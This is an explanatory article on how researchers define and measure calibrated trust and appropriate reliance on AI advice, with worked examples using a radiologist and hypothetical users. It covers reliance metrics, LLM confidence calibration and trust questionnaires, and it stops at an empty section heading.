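# Trust calibration in human-AI collaboration: how it is measured and why appropriate reliance stays hard

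## What does it mean for trust in an AI to be calibrated?

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an AI system and how well that system performs. The idea comes from research on autopilots, process controllers and other automation, where accidents had shown that operators trusted machines both too much and too little. It now guides much of the research on how people make decisions with AI advice. Even an accurate AI can make a person's decisions worse if they follow its mistakes, and it adds nothing if they ignore advice that would have helped.

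Suppose a radiologist finds nothing wrong on a chest scan, but an AI program marks a faint shadow on it as a probable tumour. Her *trust* is an attitude, the extent to which she expects the program to help her find tumours when she is unsure of the answer and a mistake would do harm. The program's *trustworthiness* is how well it actually detects tumours. Her *reliance* is what she does about the mark, whether she orders a biopsy or leaves her report as it stands. A colleague could observe her reliance directly, but would have to ask her about her trust and compare the program's marks with biopsy results to assess its trustworthiness.

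### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to machines. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, call this the most common definition in research on trust in AI. Uncertainty and vulnerability matter because a person who already knows the answer, or who has nothing to lose, does not need to trust the agent.

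Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. They use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is one of the attitudes. The radiologist may believe that the program caught two tumours she missed last year. That belief increases her trust, and her trust inclines her to order the biopsy, but the patient may refuse. Lee and See's own examples are operators who trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or who find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

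People also rely on systems they do not trust. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers who treat a high acceptance rate for AI-written code as a measure of trust. They point out that many developers use AI assistants whose accuracy they distrust. Trust can also change without much change in reliance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the earliest experiments on trust calibration, which Bauhs and Cooke presented in 1994. Information about an expert system helped users match their confidence to its reliability, but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

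### What trust rests on

Lee and See built on a model of trust between people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. They distinguished this willingness from the risk a person actually takes. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, if a hospital required a biopsy for every mark the program made, the radiologist would follow the program each time, and no one could tell from her conduct whether she trusted it.

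Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three qualities that one party sees in another:

- *Ability* is skill within a specific domain. A firm may trust an analyst with a calculation and not with an important customer.
- *Benevolence* is the wish to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit motive.
- *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the trusting person accepts.

For machines, Lee and See replaced ability with performance (what the automation does and how reliably), integrity with process (whether its algorithms suit the situation), and benevolence with purpose (whether people use it as its designers intended). Users can misjudge all three, so Scharowski and colleagues distinguish perceived trustworthiness, the user's assessment, from actual trustworthiness, a property of the system.

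Whether a machine can have anything like benevolence is disputed. Baltes and colleagues report that some philosophers believe trust requires the possibility of betrayal and that current AI cannot betray anyone because it is not conscious. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, accept the distinction between trust and reliance but observe that users often treat automated systems as if they had intentions, and so move from merely relying on them to trusting them. Calibration researchers can largely avoid this dispute if they equate trustworthiness with task performance, which they can measure. But under that definition, a person who trusts an accurate program less because they doubt the motives of the company behind it would be classed as badly calibrated.

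### Calibration, resolution and specificity

*Calibration* is one of three properties Lee and See used to describe well-fitted trust. It is the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. They drew it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. Trust above the line is overtrust, which exceeds what the system can do, and trust below it is distrust, which falls short.

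*Resolution* is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. A program might be nearly always right on clear scans but little better than chance on blurred ones. If a radiologist trusts it almost equally on both, her trust has poor resolution. In studies of AI advice, good resolution means that trust rises and falls with the AI's reliability from case to case.

*Specificity* is how far trust depends on the particular part of the system or the particular moment. With high functional specificity, the radiologist trusts the program's tumour marks and doubts its fracture marks if it detects tumours well and fractures poorly. With high temporal specificity, her trust drops when the hospital installs a new scanner that the program handles badly, and recovers when an update fixes the problem. With low specificity, she holds one opinion of the whole program and changes it slowly.

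None of the three can be identified by looking at the person alone. For their survey of trust calibration, Wischnewski and colleagues searched more than 1,000 papers and kept 96, including only studies that compared people's trust with some known or stated ability of the system. They excluded, for instance, experiments that only compared trust with and without an explanation. An explanation that raises trust improves calibration if people had underrated the system, but worsens it if they had overrated it.

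Calibration also doesn't depend on how a person arrived at the right level of trust. Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which fits the system's real performance, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. A radiologist who has read forged performance reports may be justified in trusting a program far too much. Another may arrive at the right level of trust by luck. Calibration in Lee and See's sense corresponds to well-grounded trust, so the lucky radiologist counts as calibrated, though nothing would keep her calibrated if the program changed.

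### From misplaced trust to misplaced reliance

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) provide the terms for the resulting behaviour. *Misuse* is relying too much on automation, which can lead operators to stop monitoring it properly. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers had set the alarm without considering how rare the fault was. When a fault is rare enough, most alarms are false even with a good detector, and operators learn to ignore them.

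Lee and See give one example of too much trust and one of too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

Research on AI advice applies the same pair of ideas to single answers. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. A person whose overall trust fits the AI's accuracy can still make these errors, as a small calculation shows.

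Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One user knows the AI is right 80% of the time and accepts 80 answers at random, of which about 64 will be right and 16 wrong. Another user accepts exactly the 80 right answers.

| | Accepts 80 at random | Accepts the 80 right ones |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 16 | 0 |
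| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 16 | 0 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 4 | 20 |

If an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, two users can each accept 80 of its answers, matching its accuracy, and still get different results. Rejecting an answer means choosing the opposite one, so a user who accepts answers at random makes 68 correct decisions on average (64 accepted and 4 overturned), while a user who accepts only the correct answers makes 100. The random user would do better by accepting every answer, which gives 80 correct decisions, but this wouldn't show an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since it includes all 20 errors.

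The random user lacks resolution. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of loss. One comes from following an AI too often or too seldom. The other, discrimination loss, comes from failing to tell the cases where the AI's advice is better from those where one's own judgement is. The discerning user in the example is an ideal, because real users have only clues to which answers are wrong, and the AI's errors often look just like its correct answers.

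### The two-stage advice experiment

To see whether people can tell good advice from bad, researchers need to know what a person would have decided without the AI. If a radiologist was already going to order a biopsy, her agreement with the program wouldn't show that she relied on it. The standard experiment therefore asks people for an answer both before and after they see the AI's advice. Psychologists developed this design, called the judge-advisor system, to study how a person (the judge) uses advice from someone else (the advisor). In AI studies, the program is the advisor. Such studies multiplied from around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

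*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) follows the usual steps. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a plain-language explanation. To confirm they had read the explanation, they had to pick out the features it highlighted. Finally, they repeated their prediction and confidence rating.

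*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the AI's advice, so the informative trials are those in which the two differ. If the person was right and the AI wrong, keeping the first answer is correct and abandoning it is over-reliance. If the person was wrong and the AI right, changing the answer is correct and keeping it is under-reliance.

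*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. Twenty of them used a design with two or more steps, and four, some of them part of larger sets of studies, showed the advice together with the task. The two-step design makes reliance clearer to measure because people commit to an answer before they see the advice. A radiologist whose screen shows the program's marks as soon as the scan opens never forms that independent first opinion, so her behaviour at work may differ from her behaviour in the experiment. Another limit is that 20 of the 22 studies used novices.

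### Calibrated people and calibrated machines

In machine learning, "calibration" usually describes the AI's confidence, not the user's trust. An AI's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer being right. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose an AI gives half its answers at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half at 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.05.

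Language models have often missed this standard. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released in 2025 or earlier and found that they stated 88% confidence on average but answered 79% of questions correctly. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed the age at which a person would die and gave the probability that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

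The same test shows that models can perform similarly but differ in how well calibrated their confidence is. Five models built for step-by-step reasoning scored 54.2% on average and six ordinary chat models 52.8%, both close to the maximum possible score of 56.8%. Yet the average calibration error was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. Newer models have since replaced these, but the distinction between performance and calibration holds for any model.

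Users can be poorly calibrated even when the AI is well calibrated. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading its explanations. They call the difference the calibration gap. In their illustration, the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.46, and a person who has read only the explanation puts it at 0.95. A second measure, the discrimination gap, compares how well the model's confidence and people's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. In their experiments with GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, people tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations.

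Calibrated AI confidence also doesn't always help a person choose which answers to rely on. If the AI in the earlier example gave each of its 100 answers 80% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, but those ratings wouldn't help anyone find the 20 errors.

The radiologist therefore has four things to get right. She needs an accurate idea of how good the program is at finding tumours (*perceived competence*). Her trust has to match the program's measured performance (*trust alignment*, which is unrelated to aligning an AI's goals with human values). She has to notice the scans on which the program is likely to be wrong (*uncertainty recognition*). And she has to understand what the system discloses about its workings, limits and confidence (*transparency*). If the program marks the scan without showing its 46%, she must find the doubtful cases from the image alone.

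## How can one tell from behaviour whether people rely on an AI appropriately?

If a radiologist records her opinion of each scan before seeing the AI's marks, a researcher can later check whether her first answer, the AI's advice and her final answer were each right. Each scan then has eight possible combinations of right and wrong. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers classify these combinations in three ways, which they call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views.

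| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
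| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view compares only the advice with the final answer. If the advice and the radiologist's final answer are both wrong, she has over-relied, whatever her first answer was. The appropriateness view counts only the four combinations in which her first answer and the advice differed. The dominance view labels all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Its "over-reliance" includes dropping a wrong answer for the AI's right one, whereas most researchers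 use the word only for accepting wrong advice.

### Two users and one hundred cases

Suppose two users each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and their first answers are identical. The AI then gives its advice.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 58 | 12 |
| First answer wrong | 22 | 8 |

Without help, each user would get 70 of 100 cases right, and the AI alone gets 80. Both users reconsider only when the AI disagrees with them, which happens in 34 cases. User A switches to the AI's answer in 11 of the 22 cases where the AI is right, and keeps the original answer in 9 of the 12 where it is wrong. Adding the 58 cases where user and AI were both right at first, User A finishes with 78 right answers. User B always follows the AI and finishes with 80. Someone who could tell when to switch would finish with 92, missing only the 8 cases where the first answer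 and the advice were both wrong.

A study that compared only final accuracy would rank User B first. But User B only copied the AI's advice, so the AI alone would have given the same 80 answers. User A usually kept a correct first answer when the AI contradicted it, which saved 9 answers, but also rejected half of the correct advice that would have fixed a mistake, which lost 11.

The agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's, is also misleading. User A's rate of 80% equals the AI's accuracy, but 11 of the 80 shared answers are wrong. The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. It is 41% for User A and 100% for User B, but it doesn't account for whether the AI's advice was correct either.

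The traditional measures are the over-reliance rate, which is the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate, which is the share of right advice that they reject. User A accepts 11 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, an over-reliance rate of 55%. In 8 of those 11 cases, however, User A had given the wrong answer before seeing the advice, so the AI confirmed the mistake but did not cause it.

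Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object to the traditional measures because, without an answer given before seeing the advice, a researcher cannot distinguish a person who recognised good advice from one who happened to agree with it. They add that it matters ethically whether an AI talked a doctor out of a correct diagnosis or the doctor would have got it wrong anyway.

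Researchers also divide by different totals. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review defines over-reliance as the number of times users changed a right first answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, divided by all disagreements. For User A that is 3 out of 34, or 9%. Dividing the same 3 errors by the 12 cases in which User A was right and the AI wrong gives 25%. User A's over-reliance could therefore be 55%, 25% or 9%, so a reader comparing rates from two studies needs to check what each one counted.

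### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues replace the single score with two rates, both restricted to disagreements.

*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) = cases in which a wrong first answer became right after right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) = cases in which a right first answer stayed right after wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

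Cases where the person and the AI initially agree are left out, because one usually cannot tell from them whom the person relied on. But if both start out wrong and the person ends up right, the person did not follow the AI's advice.

| Measure | How to calculate it | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all cases | 78% | 80% |
| Agreement rate | Final answers matching the advice ÷ all cases | 80% | 100% |
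| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ disagreements | 41% | 100% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final answers after disagreement ÷ disagreements | 59% | 65% |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 55% | 100% |
| Under-reliance rate | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 14% | 0% |
| RAIR | 11 of 22 for User A, 22 of 22 for User B | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| RSR | 9 of 12 for User A, 0 of 12 for User B | 0.75 | 0.00 |

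A perfect user would score 1 on both RAIR and RSR. Schemmer and colleagues regard that as a theoretical goal, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could spot. They note that if all errors were like this, the best policy would be to always follow the AI if it performs better than the person on average, and never follow it if it performs worse. Judging each case separately helps only when some errors are recognisable.

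They also count reliance as appropriate only when the person with AI advice performs better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Neither user meets this threshold, since User A's 78 is below the AI's 80 and User B's 80 only equals it. User A would reach 81 with three more correct switches, or by keeping the right answer in all 12 cases where the AI advised a wrong one. How much each rate affects the score depends on how many cases it covers. Here a gain of 0.10 in RAIR adds 2.2 right answers, while the same gain in RSR adds 1.2.

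Schemmer and colleagues used the two rates to test explanations. About 200 online participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. One group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the verdict. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. RSR should have fallen clearly if the highlights had simply made people accept more advice, whether right or wrong.

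The researchers interpreted the low RAIR as severe under-reliance, but their choice of reviews makes this less certain. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but they picked the 16 reviews so that it would be wrong on half of them. Participants working alone got about 55% right. The task was yes-or-no, so when a participant and the AI disagreed, the participant was right slightly more often than the AI. Participants therefore had little reason to switch unless something in a particular review suggested that they should.

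When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its advice tends to raise their overall appropriate-reliance score, even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that compared AI advice with and without explanations in everyday language. Explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

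### Measuring discrimination with d-prime

Psychologists have long used d-prime (*d′*), a measure from signal detection theory, to assess how well people tell two kinds of thing apart, such as a faint tone and silence. Applied to advice, it compares how often a person accepts right advice with how often they accept wrong advice.

*d′* = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

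The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often scores 0, whether they accept most advice or very little. The score therefore measures how well someone tells right advice from wrong, separately from how readily they accept advice in general.

Over all 100 cases, User A accepts 86% of right advice and 55% of wrong advice, which gives a *d′* of 0.97. Over the 34 disagreements alone, User A accepts 50% and 25%, and *d′* falls to 0.67. User B accepts everything, so both shares are 100%. In that case *d′* has no finite value, so researchers usually adjust such extreme shares slightly before calculating it.

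User A's two scores differ because the score over all 100 cases also reflects the user's own skill at the task. A third user with the same first answers who tossed a coin at every disagreement would have a *d′* of 0 over the disagreements. Over all 100 cases, this user's *d′* would be 0.57, because advice that a skilled user already agrees with is more often right. In a study that doesn't record first answers, people may therefore appear to judge the AI well when they are only good at the task.

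Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) used *d′* in a study of this kind, *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. They analysed data from 93 students who identified ships through a simulated periscope, with advice from a talking system that was right half the time. For one group, the system's voice rose, as if asking a question, on whichever part of its advice was wrong. This group's average *d′* was 4.54, compared with 2.06 for a group that heard a flat voice and 2.16 for a group that heard the voice rise at random.

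For a person with no bias toward accepting or rejecting advice, a *d′* of 2.06 means accepting about 85% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice, and 4.54 means about 99% and 1%. The flat-voice group did as well as it did partly because the researchers had told everyone that the system struggled in haze and fog. The students accepted or rejected the advice without first giving an answer of their own, so their scores combine skill at recognising ships with skill at judging the system. Skill at recognising ships does not explain the difference between the groups, because the researchers assigned students to them at random.

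### The AI's influence on a decision

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, focus instead on how much an AI sways human judgement, which they call technology dominance. It has a harmful part, automation bias, where the AI leads people into mistakes, and a helpful part, algorithm appreciation. They demonstrated the approach with four medical case studies.

According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the dominance view measures this influence with odds ratios, whereas the appropriateness view uses proportions. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one situation by the odds in another. Before the advice, User A's odds of being right are 70 to 30, or 2.3. Afterwards they are 78 to 22, or 3.5, so the odds ratio is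 about 1.5. For User B it is 1.7. The overall ratio is again higher for the person who copies, which is a good reason to measure helpful and harmful influence separately, as Cabitza and colleagues do.

Some of the same researchers have since developed further measures. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) found that AI influenced decisions about X-rays the most. With MRI scans, people tended to keep their first answers, which limited how much the AI could help. Agreement scores had missed such differences.

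When the answer is a number, researchers can measure influence by how far a person moves towards the advice.

*Weight of advice* = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a radiologist estimates that a tumour is 10 mm wide, the program estimates 20 mm, and she settles on 14 mm. She has moved 4 mm of the 10 mm between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 4/10, or 0.4. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review gives this fraction upside down.) A weight of 0 means that she ignored the program, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted its estimate. If the tumour is really 11 mm wide, the advice made her estimate worse, but the weight is still 0.4. On a yes-or-no question, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and its average over the cases where the person and the program initially disagree is the switch rate.

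Researchers have not settled on one of these approaches. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 10 took the traditional view, 10 the appropriateness view and 2 the dominance view. The most common measure was final accuracy, used in 16 studies. Thirteen measured over-reliance specifically but only 8 measured under-reliance, so the literature is better suited to detecting people who trust an AI too much than people who make too little use of its help.

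Seven of the 22 studies used a simulated AI, and 20 used novices as participants. Novices may have few clues to help them spot an AI's mistakes, so their RSR may be a poor guide to a practising radiologist's. The review's tally of which interventions improved "appropriate reliance" combines results that are not strictly comparable, because the term means different things under the three views.

### Following too often and following in the wrong cases

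RAIR and RSR describe what a person did, but not the best they could have done with the information available. Guo and colleagues use statistical decision theory to define that benchmark. They treat each case as a choice between the person's own first answer and the AI's recommendation. The *reliance level* is how often the person chooses the AI's recommendation when the two differ, which for User A is 14 times out of 34.

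They then compare four scores:

1. The *rational baseline* is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always keeping the first answer. In the example it is 80.
2. The *rational benchmark* is what an ideal reasoner would score by choosing between the two recommendations case by case, using everything the person could see.
3. The *mis-reliant benchmark* is what the same ideal reasoner would score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.
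4. The *behavioural score* is what the person actually achieved.

The difference between the second and third scores is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The difference between the third and fourth is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, so that results from different experiments are on the same scale.

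The benchmark depends on what clues the person has. If the scans contain enough information to show who is right each time, the ideal reasoner scores 92. Now suppose that the only clue is whether a scan is blurred. Of the 34 disagreements, 24 are on clear scans, where the AI is right 20 times, and 10 are on blurred ones, where it is right twice. The ideal reasoner then follows the AI on clear scans, ignores it on blurred ones, and scores 86. User A's losses differ considerably between the two cases.

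| | Scans show who is right | Blur is the only clue |
|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 92 | 86 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark for User A | 84 | 79.3 |
| User A's score | 78 | 78 |
| Reliance loss, in right answers | 8 | 6.7 |
| Discrimination loss, in right answers | 6 | 1.3 |

In the first situation, User A has two problems of similar size. In the second, most of the loss comes from following the AI too rarely, so a simple reminder of its accuracy might help more than training in spotting its errors.

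If the scans gave no clues about who is right, the best policy would be to follow the AI in all 34 disagreements, as User B does, since the AI is right in 22 of them. But when the scans do show who is right, User B loses 12 right answers, and all 12 count as reliance loss. A person who follows the AI every time never chooses between cases, so their discrimination loss is always zero. A low discrimination loss is therefore weak evidence of good judgement in someone who almost always or almost never follows the AI.

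In real experiments the benchmark is hard to estimate because each case may be unique, so no one can count how often an AI is right about cases exactly like it. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit for the benchmark by treating the recorded data as if each case revealed its own answer, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. They used the upper limit to reanalyse three published experiments and confirmed their conclusions with the lower one.

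In the first experiment, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal reasoner would have gained little from the participants' judgments, so the design was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI could do better together than apart.

The second, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, used multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve performance further, and the original researchers suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, which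 suggests that adjusting people's overall trust would not have helped much.

In the third, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's prediction from the start. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that predicting first brought people closer to the right level of reliance but made them slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. Asking for a first answer, as the two-stage advice experiment does, may therefore change the behaviour that researchers want to measure.

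The framework also explains two findings that seem to conflict. Many studies find that people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of the errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people follow it too much. Both can be true of someone who follows the AI in the wrong cases, and following it more or less often would not fix that.

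Guo and colleagues acknowledge some limits of their method. It assumes that the person picks one of two answers, so it does not fit a radiologist who settles on a size between her own estimate and the program's. Misjudging the AI and misjudging oneself both produce discrimination loss, and the method does not separate the two errors.

### What participants knew

Researchers can judge that people relied on an AI badly only if they can define what relying on it well would have meant. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that many experiments do not meet this requirement. Participants need to know the possible outcomes, their available choices, how the researchers will score each choice, and enough about how the evidence relates to the outcomes to work out the best choice. If they lack any of this information,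 they will make different guesses about it, and the researchers will mistake those guesses for errors of judgement.

Their main example is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. Participants learn that the AI is 80% accurate, see its "confidence" in each prediction, and lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that is late or turn down one that is on time. The researchers find that explanations make people follow wrong predictions more often and conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. But they never tell participants how common delays are or what "confidence" means. It could be the chance that this particular prediction is right, or how often the AI is right about flights of that kind, whatever it predicts. Without this information, even a perfect reasoner could not work out when to follow the AI. Clearly stating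 the chance that each prediction is right would fix the study.

Hullman and colleagues also reject scoring people against outcomes. A person who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has decided well even if the day stays dry. Similarly, someone who follows an AI that is usually right, on a case with no sign of trouble, has not relied on it badly just because the advice was wrong. RAIR, RSR and the traditional rates would all count that case as a failure. These measures accurately record what happened, but over a few cases they can reflect luck as much as judgement.

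Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their standard applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to find the best choice in at least one version of the experiment, and only 7 did so in every version. Only 7 of the 39 scored decisions by the same rule they used to pay participants, and 14 paid everyone a flat rate. Schemmer and colleagues' later hotel-review study has a similar gap, because participants practised on two reviews with feedback but never learned how accurate the AI was.

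Such experiments can still support some conclusions. If researchers randomly assign people to see advice with or without an explanation, and one group makes more correct decisions, the explanation probably caused the difference. But the researchers cannot conclude that the other group reasoned badly.

When participants have enough information, Hullman and colleagues can trace a poor decision to one of four sources. The person may have started with a wrong idea of how common each outcome is, misread the display, failed to revise their belief correctly, or chosen badly given what they believed. A radiologist who ignores a correct mark from the AI might have made any of these mistakes, and counting her decisions would not show which. To find out, researchers have to ask her how likely she thinks a tumour is, before and after she sees the mark.

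All of these methods need a right answer to score against. Benk and Sokol (2026) point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that Guo and colleagues' framework works only once the decision problem is settled.

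## What does a single trust score measure, and does it predict reliance?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people about it rather than by counting how often they accept or reject advice. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. The radiologist might rate twelve statements about her program at the end of a shift, and a researcher would average her answers into a trust score of, say, 5.2 out of 7. Such scores distinguish clearly good systems from clearly bad ones, but they only weakly predict whether she will follow the program's advice, and even more weakly whether she will follow it in the right cases.

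### Twelve statements about a system

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues proposed the most widely used trust questionnaire in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), a report for the US Air Force. A journal version followed in 2000. People rate each of twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven mostly express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable". To get a single score, researchers reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve.

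Earlier questionnaires followed each researcher's own theory of trust. Jian and colleagues wanted to start from what people mean by the word, and they worked in three steps:

1. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether 138 words had to do with trust. They also described trust and distrust in writing, which supplied 38 more words. After dropping irrelevant and ambiguous words, the researchers had a list of 96.
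2. Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some of them considered trust in general, some trust between people, and some trust in automated systems.
3. Thirty people, ten for each kind of trust, took the 30 words most closely tied to trust or distrust and rated the similarity of every possible pair, 435 in all.

The researchers then grouped the words that people had rated as similar and used the groups to write twelve statements about trust in machines. They turned "cruel" and "harm" into a statement about harmful outcomes, and a group containing "reliability", "honesty", "friendship" and "love" into "The system is reliable".

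Jian and colleagues concluded from the second step that trust and distrust could be treated as two ends of one dimension, so distrust did not need a separate scale. The more closely people tied a word to trust, the less they tied it to distrust. For automated systems, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was −0.95, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship.

However, that correlation is between average ratings of words, and nobody in the study rated a system they had used. The radiologist may agree that "dependable" and "misleading" are opposites and still find her program dependable on clear scans and misleading on blurred ones.

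Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales (2025) also point out that participants rated words, while the finished questionnaire consists of statements. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested those statements. Jian and colleagues themselves called the scale a proposal that still needed validation. They suggested letting a system's performance decline and checking whether people both relied on it less and rated it lower.

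### How researchers use and shorten the scale

Researchers have since applied the questionnaire to many kinds of AI, often with changes. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the trust questionnaires they borrow, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Few check that the altered version still works. Some researchers combine all twelve ratings into one score, while others report trust and distrust separately. Only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure and report distrust.

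Other researchers find twelve statements too many, so they write a few of their own or ask a single question about how much people trust the AI. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that counted 30 scales for trust in technology and many single questions. Researchers often use a home-made question in only one study, so its results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

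The absolute level of a score is also hard to interpret. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found evidence that the original Jian scale skews answers towards positive ratings, so the radiologist's 5.2 may partly reflect the questionnaire. The points on the scale don't correspond to levels of accuracy either, so if her program finds 80% of tumours, a researcher cannot say whether 5.2 is too high, too low or about right. The researcher can check whether her score rises when the program improves, but calibration in Lee and See's sense also requires her level of trust to match the program's capability.

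### One dimension or two?

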